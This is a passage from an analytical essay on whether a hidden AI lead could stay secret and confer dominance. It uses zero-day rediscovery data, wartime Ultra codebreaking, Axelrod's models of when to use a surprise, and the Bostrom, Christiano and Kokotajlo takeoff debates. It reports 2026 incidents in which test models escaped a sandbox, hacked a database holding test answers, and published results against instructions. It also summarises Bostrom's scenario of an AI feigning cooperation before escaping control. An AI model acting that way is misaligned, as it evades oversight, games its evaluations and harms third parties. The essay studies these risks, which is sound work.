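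The two figures differ because they measure different things. The 5.7 percent is the median of yearly figures that vary widely, and it comes from a larger set of exploits, including some whose status nobody could establish. Anyone quoting the study should choose one figure and say which it is. Practitioners may also find both too low. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Mr Brown of the security firm Exodus, who put the average shelf life nearer to one year, which would make r about 1.

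| Time since discovery | Still secret if r = 0.059 | If r = 0.145 | If r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 97% | 93% | 61% |
| 1 year | 94% | 87% | 37% |
| 5 years | 74% | 48% | under 1% |
| 10 years | 55% | 23% | under 0.01% |

The two RAND rates give nearly the same chance of keeping the flaw secret during a six-month plan, but over ten years the chance is more than twice as high under the lower rate.

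A stockpile of flaws lasts much longer than any one flaw in it. Suppose that a holder has ten flaws, each with r = 0.145, and that others find them independently. After five years, about five should be left, and the chance that others have found all ten is about 0.1 percent. So when someone else finds one flaw, the holder can probably still break in using another, and so keeps the capability.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND dataset is small and possibly unusual and, more importantly here, that it records when a flaw became public, not when an adversary secretly found it. A rival service that discovers the same flaw will normally keep quiet too, so both services would wrongly believe they had exclusive access. The data also leave out some 20 to 30 recent exploits that were too sensitive to share.

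In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers and counted how many had two or more independent discoverers. The share was 12.7 percent overall, and ranged from 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 percent for Android phones. These percentages are shares of all reported flaws rather than yearly rates, so they can't be compared directly with RAND's lower figures or used as r in the formula. They probably understate how often a flaw that stayed open would be rediscovered, because nobody can rediscover a flaw once the maker has repaired it. But flaws reported for a reward may be easier to find than those that a group like BUSBY keeps.

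Discoveries also tend to bunch together. Herr and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects much of the internet's traffic. It went unnoticed for years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. Similarly, nothing was published on differential cryptanalysis for more than a decade, and then several papers appeared in about two years. A constant r doesn't reflect this pattern. A holder who has been safe for five years may be in much more danger in the sixth if others have just acquired the tools or the interest to look in the same place.

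### What AI does to these lifetimes

Both sets of data end before AI models could search software for flaws effectively. An early sign of the change came in July 2025, when Google said its AI system Big Sleep had found a flaw known only to attackers in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google's intelligence on the attackers had suggested where to look, so the discovery was not quite independent, but it ended their exclusive access to the flaw before they could make much use of it.

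By 2026 AI-driven searching has almost certainly shortened the life of an ordinary zero-day, but the size of the effect is a guess. Measuring it properly would require another private stockpile like BUSBY's. If AI made others ten times as likely to find a given flaw, r would rise from 0.145 to 1.45. Half the flaws would then be gone in under six months instead of almost five years, and one year would carry as much risk as ten years did before.

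AI may also make discoveries less independent. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private and public researchers seldom found the same flaws partly because they used different techniques, and that even discoveries of deeply buried flaws could overlap a lot if everyone searched the same way. Two groups that run similar models over the same code are doing much the same search. Suppose a company's hidden model finds a thousand flaws that no public model can. Those flaws are fairly safe from discovery until somebody else has a model about as good, which may then find them all within weeks. Such a stockpile would last about as long as the company's lead in AI, so the average life of a flaw would be a poor guide to how long it lasts.

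The holder also benefits if its model finds flaws quickly, because the model can find new ones to replace those that others discover. It can also shorten the work of turning a flaw into a working exploit, which took BUSBY a median of 22 days. A discovery protects defenders only after they install a repair, and some never will. Thirteen of BUSBY's exploits worked against products whose makers had stopped issuing repairs.

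### How far apart AI developers are

Leads in AI itself are usually measured by how long open models, whose files anyone can download, lag behind closed ones, which companies run on their own machines. Epoch AI put this lag at about four months in 2026. Other companies with closed models may be even closer to the leader.

The four-month lag is an average across many tasks, and developers can tune a model to do well on the tests behind such averages. An open model may catch up on most tasks and remain well behind on the one ability that matters. The lag is also counted from a closed model's release, when its developer may already have had it for months. If AI Futures Project is right that three to nine months pass between a capability's first appearance and its announcement, the public would get an equivalent capability seven to thirteen months after the developer did.

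The lead has also changed hands often. OpenAI's GPT-4 was generally considered the best public model for about a year after its release in March 2023. Between March and August 2024, first place on Chatbot Arena passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, back to OpenAI, to Google, and back to OpenAI. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by having people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The margins were small, and the rankings covered only models that the companies had chosen to show.

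Finding a particular flaw is partly luck, so one zero-day may stay secret for a month and another for ten years. The length of a lead of this kind is more predictable because AI developers are all moving in roughly the same direction with similar methods. A rival is unlikely to match a new model in its first week and quite likely to have matched it after a year. The formula with a constant r would therefore overstate the chance of a match at the beginning and understate it later.

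### Stealing and imitating

Rivals don't need to discover a capability themselves if they can steal the model that has it. A trained model's weights, the numbers its developer adjusted in training, may fill several terabytes, but AI Frontiers describes copying them as trivial for someone with unrestricted access. It cites a RAND scale of five security levels, the highest of which would have to stop the most capable state agencies. Such an agency might at once recruit the developer's staff, tamper with hardware before delivery, and study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, thinks the strictest rules would need to cover only the small groups working directly with the weights of the best models. Hiding a model from most of a company's staff would make theft harder, since fewer people could be bribed or tricked into handing it over.

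Imitation is slower than theft but usually doesn't require breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI first showed o1, and OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had distilled R1 from o1. According to AI Frontiers, Nevo knows of no reliable way to protect a model against such methods once it is connected to the internet.

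However, competitors can't distil a model that only a dozen insiders can query. The four-month lag is for models that competitors could study and query, so the lag is probably longer for a model that its developer never releases. Competitors could still get the capability through theft, by hiring employees who bring ideas with them, or by discovering it independently.

### Whether secrecy or faster research would stretch the lead

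People who worry about hidden capabilities can reply that rivals won't look for something they believe to be impossible. GCHQ's history supports them. Ellis writes that nobody had an incentive to look for encryption without shared keys, and that the Bell report changed his mind simply by providing a counterexample. Once he knew that such encryption was conceivable, he proved it possible within minutes, though his colleagues took nearly four more years to find a practical method. But Diffie and Hellman made the same discovery without knowing that GCHQ had succeeded. Not knowing delayed the public discovery by a few years at most, at a time when few people outside government worked on cryptography.

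The argument is weaker for AI because the main possibilities are already public. Every large developer says it is trying to build models that can do AI research, and is doing so. Competitors would keep trying even if they never heard that a hidden model had succeeded. The argument is stronger for an unexpected method, or for an ability that nobody thought to test for. IBM's designers kept such a method secret for about sixteen years, even though every detail of the cipher was public.

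Another reply is that a lead could grow by itself once AI does the research. Suppose one company is four months ahead when its AI begins to do research, which makes its progress ten times as fast. Four months later, when its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made forty months of progress at the old pace. If the rival's research also speeds up tenfold, it will cover those forty months in four. The gap in ability has become ten times as large, but the rival is still four months behind in time.

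The leader's lead in calendar time grows only if something keeps the rival from speeding up as much as the leader did. A shortage of chips for experiments could do that. If the rival's research became only five times as fast, it would need eight months to cover what the leader covers in four, and it would keep falling further behind. Rivals might also miss the method that made the acceleration possible, and secrecy could help the leader most by hiding that method.

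Theft would change this calculation, because a stolen model that can do research would speed up the thief's research too. A thief with as many chips as the leader could catch up on the day of the theft and then keep pace. With half as many chips, the thief would catch up at first but then fall behind again, probably faster than before.

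## Whether the capability can be used without being revealed

A lead over rivals brings no power until its holder uses it, and most ways of using it leave evidence. Codebreakers have always had this problem. According to a set of American rules published by the NSA, intercepted messages are worthless unless commanders act on them, but "momentary tactical advantage is seldom worth the risk of compromising the source." The best record of people trying to act on intercepts while protecting their source comes from the Second World War.

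### How the Allies used Ultra

Ultra was the Allies' name for intelligence they got by breaking the high-level ciphers of Germany and its partners. Most of it came from Enigma, a machine that scrambled messages using rotors and settings that the operators changed regularly. Polish mathematicians first broke the German military version in December 1932 and passed their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. More than 10,000 people eventually worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and later in the war they were reading about 90,000 messages a month.

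All this depended on Germany continuing to trust its ciphers. Britain had already lost one source through careless use in 1927, when Stanley Baldwin's government publicly quoted decrypted Soviet messages and the Soviet Union changed its ciphers.

British intelligence therefore restricted both who could see Ultra and what they could do with it. A liaison officer would bring each summary to a commander in the field, stay while he read it, then take it back and destroy it. Early reports attributed the intelligence to an invented spy called Boniface, who supposedly ran a network of agents inside Germany. London Review of Books' *Ultra and Mediterranean Strategy 1941-1945*, a review of a book by Ralph Bennett, calls this cover story amateurish and notes that the Admiralty never used it. Churchill liked it so much that he was still mentioning Boniface in telegrams at the end of the war.

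Before commanders attacked a target found through Ultra decrypts, they normally needed a cover story that the enemy could believe. In the Mediterranean, the decrypts gave the routes of ships supplying the German and Italian armies in North Africa. The Allies sent a submarine or aircraft to pretend to discover each convoy, and made sure the convoy's crew could see it. They also sent search missions to other areas, so that their own airmen would not wonder why a single flight always found the ships. The Germans and Italians came to believe that there were about 400 Allied submarines in the Mediterranean, when there were 25. Ultra helped the Allies sink about half of the supply ships.

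The Allies sometimes took greater risks. Five ships once left Naples at a critical point in the North African fighting, and there was no time to send a search plane first. Churchill approved the attack himself, and all five sank. Because this would look suspicious, the Allies radioed congratulations to an imaginary spy in Naples. By some accounts, German codebreakers read the message and believed it.

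In the Pacific, the Americans were reading Japanese naval codes and were generally less cautious than the British. On 14 April 1943 they decrypted the travel plans of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's main fleet. Four days later their fighters shot down his aircraft. The Americans had decided that killing him was worth the risk of exposing their source because Japan considered him irreplaceable.

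### Why Germany did not work it out

Germany had plenty of evidence that Enigma had been broken. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, received reports of British warships turning up where they had no obvious reason to be, including a remote anchorage where several U-boats were meeting. He ordered reviews of Enigma's security, and each time the investigators concluded that it was secure.

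The Germans had good reasons to believe Enigma was secure. Their codebreakers were reading some British naval messages and found nothing in them to suggest that Britain was reading Enigma. Allied radar was also improving quickly, and by 1943 it could detect a surfaced U-boat's conning tower. After the war, the former U-boat commander Günter Hessler wrote a history of the campaign from German records and still gave radar as the main reason for the defeat. Radar was important, so it was a plausible explanation for losses that codebreaking had also helped to cause.

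A believable cover story protects a single attack better than it protects a long series of them. Suppose an enemy that normally finds one convoy in ten begins to find half of them. Out of twenty convoys it finds about ten. At the old rate, the chance of finding at least that many is roughly seven in a million, so the convoys' owner can be practically certain that something has changed. If the enemy holds back and finds only one convoy in five, it finds about four of the twenty, and the old rate would produce at least four about 13 percent of the time. Holding back makes the enemy much harder to detect, but it also lets about sixteen convoys through.

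Even after ruling out luck, a cipher's owner still has to decide whether radar, a spy or a broken cipher explains the enemy's success. Dönitz's staff ruled out luck but chose the wrong explanation. An analyst who suspects a hidden capability today will probably face a similar problem, because a company that keeps winning might have a secret model, or it might have better staff, more money or a good source inside a competitor.

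### The Coventry story

On the night of 14 November 1940, about 300 German bombers attacked Coventry and killed 507 civilians. Many people believe that Churchill had known the target for days and did nothing, because a strong defence would have revealed to the Germans that Britain was reading their messages. *Myth* (McIver 2002) traces this story to three books, the first by F. W. Winterbotham, a former air force officer who had organised the distribution of Ultra, the intelligence from those messages.

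The surviving records contradict it. By 12 November decrypts had revealed that a huge raid, code-named Moonlight Sonata, was coming, but they did not name the target. Martin Gilbert (2008), Churchill's biographer, found that Air Intelligence gave Churchill five possible target areas that day, all in London or the south-east. On the afternoon of the 14th Churchill was leaving for a weekend in the country when he read the latest report. He turned back because he expected an attack on London and did not want to be away during it. He spent much of the evening on the roof of the Air Ministry waiting for the bombers, which went to Coventry. In an account published by the International Churchill Society, his private secretary John Colville recalled that there had been no dilemma, since nobody knew the target until the Germans pointed their radio guidance beam at Coventry.

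One warning did name Coventry. An Air Staff note in The National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water”* records that a German prisoner told his room-mate about a colossal raid on Coventry and Birmingham, planned for some time between the 15th and the 20th. Gilbert writes that analysts doubted this because newer information pointed to London. Since the warning came from a prisoner, Britain could have acted on it without putting Ultra at risk.

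The government did try to stop the raid, but failed. At three o'clock that morning, it ordered a counter-plan that included attacking German airfields and interfering with the guidance beams. About a hundred British fighters took off once the beams revealed the target. Coventry also had five times as many anti-aircraft guns per head as London, partly because Churchill had ordered reinforcements a week earlier.

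Commanders delayed or called off some attacks to protect Ultra as a source, but there is no evidence in Ultra's history of a sacrifice on the scale of the Coventry story, which people still tell as proof that a government will sacrifice a city for a secret.

### Thirty years of silence

In May 1945 Churchill asked the people who had received Ultra intelligence never to reveal it. He wanted to protect future codebreaking and to keep the Germans from blaming their defeat on Ultra. Most of them obeyed for 29 years. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a secret shared by 10,000 people would have had about a 31 percent chance of lasting that long.

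The secret was never complete, because John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, told the Soviet Union during the war that Britain had broken Enigma. In 1967 the Polish historian Władysław Kozaczuk published an account of the Polish successes, but it had little effect abroad. Gustave Bertrand, a retired French intelligence officer, published another in 1973, and Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* followed with official permission in 1974. Deutsch's *The Influence of Ultra on World War II* credits Bertrand and Winterbotham with prompting the many disclosures that followed.

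Historians disagree about how much Ultra achieved. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and edited the official history, thought the war would have lasted at least two years longer without it. Jeffrey Richelson puts the figure nearer three months, because the United States could have dropped an atomic bomb on Germany in the late summer of 1945. Either way, the Allies got a great deal of use out of Ultra for years without losing it, so a capability can be very useful even when its use is limited to keep it secret.

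### When to risk a secret

*The Rational Timing of Surprise*, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979), analyzes this trade-off for resources such as broken codes, double agents and new weapons, which can surprise an opponent but may be lost once used. Occasions to use the resource arise one after another, and most have low stakes. The owner does best by setting a threshold in advance and using the resource only when the stakes exceed it.

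Axelrod illustrates this with a dice game. His results fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can stop after any roll and collect $3 for every spot showing. On average, players who always take the first roll win $7. Those who wait for a three or higher do best, winning an average of $8.25. Those who wait for a six lose an average of $3 because they pay for too many rolls.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) applied the idea to secret ways of breaking into computers. The stealth of such a resource, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner uses it now, and its persistence, P, is the chance if the owner leaves it alone. Future gains are discounted by w, so that with w = 0.9 a gain next year is worth 90 percent of the same gain today. V is what the resource is worth on average to an owner who uses it as well as possible.

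Suppose that the stakes this year are s. An owner who uses the resource gains s now and has a chance S of still having it next year, which is worth s + wSV in total. An owner who waits has wPV. Using it is better when

s + wSV > wPV, or s > w(P − S)V

For an example, let w = 0.9, P = 0.9 and S = 0.3, and let the stakes in any year be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Then w(P − S) is 0.54, and the threshold, T, is 0.54V. To find V, start with the value of waiting, which is 0.81V. The stakes exceed T with probability 1 − T, and when they do, using the resource is better than waiting by (1 − T)/2 on average. So

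V = 0.81V + (1 − T)²/2

With T = 0.54V, the solution is V ≈ 0.82 and T ≈ 0.44. The owner should skip the least important 44 percent of years and use the resource in the other 56 percent or so. Using it every year would yield only 0.68.

The next table keeps everything else the same and changes only the stealth.

| Chance of surviving use (S) | Threshold (T) | Share of years in which to use it | Value (V) |
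|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 49% | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 56% | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 83% | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 100% | 2.63 |

When using the resource is no riskier than leaving it alone, as in the last row, the owner should use it all the time. Persistence raises the threshold, because an owner who is sure to have the resource next year can wait. The average zero-day in the RAND data would have a P of about 0.87. If AI models shorten the lives of these flaws, owners will have more reason to use them quickly and for less important purposes, which should make the owners easier to catch.

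### Rare and very large stakes

Someone who wanted to dominate a country would care little about ordinary years. If each year in the worked example also had a 2 percent chance of bringing an opportunity worth 100, the threshold would rise to about 5.4, far more than any ordinary year can offer. The owner would therefore do best not to use the capability until that opportunity came, and until then anyone watching for signs of use would see none.

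Axelrod and Iliev likewise warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate. Several low-stakes years without an incident are therefore weak evidence that a rival has no hidden capability. Axelrod also suggested in 1979 that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large.

However, the owner may lose the resource while waiting. In this example, the owner has only about a 17 percent chance of still having it when the opportunity arrives if its persistence is 0.9, and about a 67 percent chance if its persistence is 0.99. A capability that others are likely to match within a year is therefore a poor one to save for a rare opportunity, and most leads in AI seem to be of this kind.

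The model also leaves out two things that matter for dominance. First, it treats the stakes as random, but a holder with a powerful enough capability could create the opportunity instead of waiting for it. Second, the owner in the model holds back only to be able to use the resource again, so a holder who expected one use to settle the matter would have no reason to protect the secret afterwards. The rule can explain why such a holder would stay quiet for a long time, but it gives no reason to expect restraint when the decisive opportunity comes.

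One of Axelrod's suggestions about treaties is relevant for the same reason. He points out that negotiators can sometimes divide an agreement into stages of roughly equal importance, so that a surprise is never unusually rewarding for either side.

### Threats require disclosure

Another way to get power from a weapon is to threaten people with it, but this only works if the other side has heard of the weapon. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long (2017) illustrate the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but has not yet told anyone. They explain that governments cannot always solve this by announcing a capability, because some capabilities stop working once the enemy understands them. A vague claim may sound like a bluff, and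 a demonstration may teach the enemy how to defeat the capability.

During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of that ability. In 1983, by contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying about it. Publishing them risked little because the interception method was ordinary and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications.

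These cases fit a more general finding in *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long's longer study of peacetime competition. States are more likely to reveal a secret capability when it could be duplicated and the adversary may not be able to counter it, and more likely to hide one that is unique and easy to defeat.

A government can also show what a weapon does without explaining how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft could evade radar, while apparently feeding them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses two of these aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, as case studies in deliberately revealing a capability. Holmes (2020) makes a similar point in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, and also objects to total secrecy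 because people who have never practised with a weapon in realistic conditions may find that it performs badly, or not at all, when they need it.

That objection partly applies to a hidden AI model, though less than to a warship. The model's owner can rehearse many tasks on private copies of the software the target uses. Rehearsing how a government, a market or a crowd will react is much harder.

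Green and Long's finding suggests that many AI developers would rather reveal a new capability than hide it, since competitors will probably duplicate it anyway and an impressive demonstration attracts customers and investors. Their evidence is about states in long military competitions, so it may not apply to a few executives pursuing their own plans. But those executives, like states, couldn't threaten anyone with a capability without revealing it. While it stayed hidden, they could use it to learn things, make money and prepare, but not to make anyone obey.

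### Which uses leave the least evidence

Some uses of a hidden capability are far easier to notice than others. The table lists uses roughly from least to most noticeable. The figures for cyberattacks and for the Chinese export ban come from Axelrod and Iliev.

| Use | What others might notice | A known case |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages that the holder already receives | Nothing, unless the holder acts on them | Germany trusted Enigma until the end of the war |
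| Advising the holder's own leaders | Unusually good decisions | No measured case |
| Trading on markets | Large profits, and records of each trade | Renaissance Technologies: famous returns, secret methods |
| Breaking into computers to copy data | Traces on the victim's machines | Attacks using zero-days lasted 312 days on average |
| Sabotage that looks like a malfunction | Equipment that keeps failing | Stuxnet: 17 months before anyone detected it |
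| Open sabotage | Equipment that stops working | Saudi Aramco: noticed promptly |
| Coercion or force | The act, and usually who is behind it | China's 2010 halt to rare-earth exports: obvious at once |

Reading other people's messages and getting advice are the easiest uses to hide because they need no contact with anyone outside the holder's organisation. Crypto AG's customers sent their messages over the air, so the NSA could collect them without touching the customers' machines. A chief executive who asks an unreleased model how to handle a negotiation also leaves no trace outside the company, and the other side sees only that the executive is well prepared.

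Trading is a little more exposed. Exchanges and brokers keep records, and large orders move prices. Renaissance Technologies, an American hedge fund, earned extraordinary returns for about three decades without outsiders learning how. But people in finance knew about the returns, so its method was a shallow secret. The firm also limited the size of its most successful fund, partly because bigger trades would have pushed prices against it. A holder with a better method might make several billion dollars without attracting much notice, but probably could not buy up a large part of the economy that way.

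Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the best evidence on disguised sabotage. It infected the control system of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and made centrifuges speed up in short bursts that damaged them without destroying them, while the control panel showed nothing unusual. It temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. Outsiders discovered it only because the code spread beyond its target. The *New York Times* described the American role in June 2012, about two years after the discovery.

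All that care delayed Iran's programme by perhaps six months. The worm's makers could have done more damage if they had been willing to let Iran notice it, which is the convoy problem again. Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco did not limit its damage to stay hidden. It spread to 30,000 of the company's workstations, but Aramco noticed promptly, stopped it, and finished cleaning up within four days.

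China's ban on rare earth exports shows how quickly open coercion can use up an advantage. In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China stopped exporting rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. China controlled 97 percent of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. China never admitted to a political motive, but the timing left little doubt. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China used a valuable resource on too small a dispute.

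This order has exceptions. A clumsy break-in may be discovered sooner than skilful sabotage, and a victim who notices an attack may not disclose it publicly. The 312-day average also covers only attacks that somebody eventually found. But on the whole, the uses that bring power fastest are also the easiest to see. Anyone assessing a claim of hidden dominance should therefore ask which uses it depends on. If the holder uses the capability only to read and advise, outsiders may well see nothing, but the claim then needs an explanation of how good advice turned into control over people who never agreed to it.

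### The AI incidents of 2026

Three incidents from 2026 give some idea of how long it takes people to notice what an AI agent has done and to work out whose agent it was. None was a covert campaign by people, and as far as anyone has shown, the agents had no instructions to attack anybody.

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of versions of its GPT-5.6 Sol model without the usual safeguards, and of a stronger, unreleased model. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database containing the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

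The victim therefore noticed the attack within five days of its start, but nobody identified the source for nine days. During those nine days OpenAI apparently did not know what its own models had done. A holder that cannot keep track of its models will struggle to follow any careful policy about when to use them.

In an earlier incident, an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private. It hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later. The post was public from the start, but outsiders learned its significance only when the company explained it.

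A third incident, on 18 June, involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It came to light in August, but the Australian government heard about it only on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Detection lag depends on who is detecting, and the government was among the last to know even though it was one of the parties best placed to respond.

These lags are at best a rough guide to how long people who were trying to hide could avoid detection. The agents wanted to pass a test or publish a result and seem to have made little effort to cover their tracks, so deliberate attackers might have stayed hidden for longer. Efforts to hide would probably have hindered attribution even more than detection. In July, OpenAI used its own records to trace the attack to itself, then told the public. A company that had ordered such an attack would have kept its role secret.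 Hugging Face would still have discovered a break-in, but it would have had to find the culprit among several AI companies and many skilled human hackers.

The incidents also show that a general ability to break into computers, unlike the Allies' ability to read Enigma, may survive even when everyone finds out about it. If Germany had learned that Britain was reading its messages, it could have ended the capability by changing its ciphers. Hugging Face could repair the weaknesses that the models had used, but the models could still look for others, there or elsewhere. Such an ability could therefore have a high S, Axelrod and Iliev's measure of whether a resource survives its use. Its holder has less reason for restraint than the Allies had, because the main risk is how other people react. After the GitHub incident, OpenAI voluntarily withdrew the model. According to one of its safety researchers,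 the company then improved its safeguards and resumed using the model internally.

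## Whether a hidden lead is enough to dominate, and when that would show

A company whose models can keep breaking into computers, even after the public has learned of an attack, has a lasting advantage over its victims, but that alone doesn't let it dominate a country. The company's leaders would have to turn the advantage into money, favorable laws, political office or weapons, and other people tend to notice such gains.

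### Bostrom's argument

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a "singleton", his term for a single decision-making body able to solve every major global coordination problem. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government.

Bostrom's answer depends mainly on the speed of the takeoff, his term for the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of a reading guide to his book, summarises that the leader in past technology races was usually a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest competitor. If the takeoff lasted a few days, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had begun. If it lasted decades, ideas would spread and many projects would go through it together. Bostrom thinks a takeoff of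 several months could go either way. Progress would be accelerating, so a project that began only slightly late might still be far weaker when the leader finished.

He expects governments to monitor or take over such projects if they see an intelligence explosion coming. They could easily watch a very large project, but they might fail to trace a small one that planned for secrecy from the start.

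Bostrom also describes how a takeover might go if the AI itself, rather than its owners, were the conspirator. According to *Superintelligence 8*, the next part of the guide, the AI first prepares in secret. It makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and, if necessary, escapes human control. Once it is strong enough, it carries out the plan openly. The plan could draw on six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, which is a far higher standard than being better than the best public model.

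The same two phases would apply to a group of people with a powerful AI working for them. A warning would help outsiders only if it came before the preparation ended.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that intelligence does not reliably bring power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous advantage over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He asked whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, which has a much smaller brain but is not ruled by elephants.

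The AI researcher Paul Christiano made an economic objection in the same reading guide. New technologies normally spread because their owners earn more by selling them than by keeping them to themselves. A small group that didn't share its technology would have to outdo everyone else's research and production combined. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive. By the same estimate, a company spending $100 billion a year would need to become about 100 times as productive, so the objection is weaker for today's largest developers than it was for the teams of 2014.

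One reader replied that a project would not need to outproduce the world if it could take control of a small but crucial part of it, such as the armies of the major powers. Christiano thought a government was more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing everyone else's. Much of the later argument depends on whether the holder of a hidden capability would have to compete with existing institutions or could capture them.

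### Kokotajlo's case for a short lead

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now heads AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if the takeoff was gradual. He started from Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of the rest could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. Leads of this length are common in technology, and he saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would get into such a position.

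In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he says this argument confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each project does all its own research, the second falls further behind in ideas but stays the same time behind, like the rival in the earlier example that stayed four months behind. In practice, much of a project's progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use, which he compares to a strong wind pushing both cars. Both go faster without the distance between them growing much, so the second car needs less time to cover that distance.

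Suppose the leader has private ideas that a rival would need three years to match at today's pace, and shared discoveries then make everyone ten times as fast. The rival now needs less than four months. Kokotajlo estimates that dominating a world that moves ten times as fast takes a three-year lead, so the leader has about a tenth of the lead it needs. To stay three years ahead, it would have to collect ten times as many private ideas, which he says would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

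Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still accepts its claims that a short lead could be decisive when progress is fast and that leads of a few months to a few years are common. He no longer thinks a leader could easily keep such a lead while everyone else speeds up, unless the leader makes a large part of the progress itself. He guesses that a single corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough, but he does not derive this figure.

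A secret project whose own AI does most of its research would come close to that exception, because its rivals would not share in the acceleration. The correction therefore makes dominance less likely when AI research is spread over many companies, but reduces the likelihood much less when one company has accelerated alone.

The review also makes clear that Kokotajlo imagined a corporation taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery," not by fighting a war against it. Christiano's 10,000-fold estimate has little bearing on such a plan. In Kokotajlo's more recent policy proposal, *AI 2040*, which he discussed with Lawfare, the United States and China become extremely open with each other about AI research so that neither feels forced to race. This openness would also make it harder for one project to hoard its ideas.

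### What a lead of three or nine months buys

AI Futures Project guesses that three to nine months pass between a capability's appearance and its announcement, which gives a rough size for a hidden lead. A common scale for expressing that lead as a difference in ability is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

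If the time horizon doubles every d months, a lead of m months multiplies it by 2^(m/d). Estimates made in 2026 put the doubling time at about four months. The table also shows the multipliers for the same leads if progress became faster.

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 9 months | 4.8 times | 23 times | 512 times |

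At the current pace, if the best public model can do tasks that take a person ten hours, a hidden model nine months ahead could do tasks that take about 48 hours. Its owner could hand over a week's work at a time instead of a day's. This is a considerable commercial advantage, but it does not multiply the owner's money, votes or soldiers by 4.8.

The scale measures success at well-defined tasks, mostly in software, with nobody trying to stop the model. Taking over a government would require many steps in sequence, against people who react. A plan of twenty steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, would work about once in a million attempts. Someone patient with the hidden capability could retry some steps after failing, but many political moves allow only one attempt.

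The time horizon does not measure productivity, but if it did, reaching Christiano's 10,000-fold figure would take about thirteen doublings, or roughly four and a half years at the current pace. The 100-fold increase for a company with $100 billion to spend would take a little over two years. Both periods are far longer than the gaps that seem to separate the leading AI developers.

The scale could also understate the importance of a hidden lead. A small improvement may, for instance, take a model from always failing to break into a bank's systems to usually succeeding. The right-hand column shows why a lead that looks harmless now would not stay that way if AI sped up AI research.

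### The atomic monopoly

The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 can test whether exclusive possession of a hugely powerful weapon is enough for dominance. It cannot show what a hidden weapon would do, because the bomb was public knowledge after Hiroshima.

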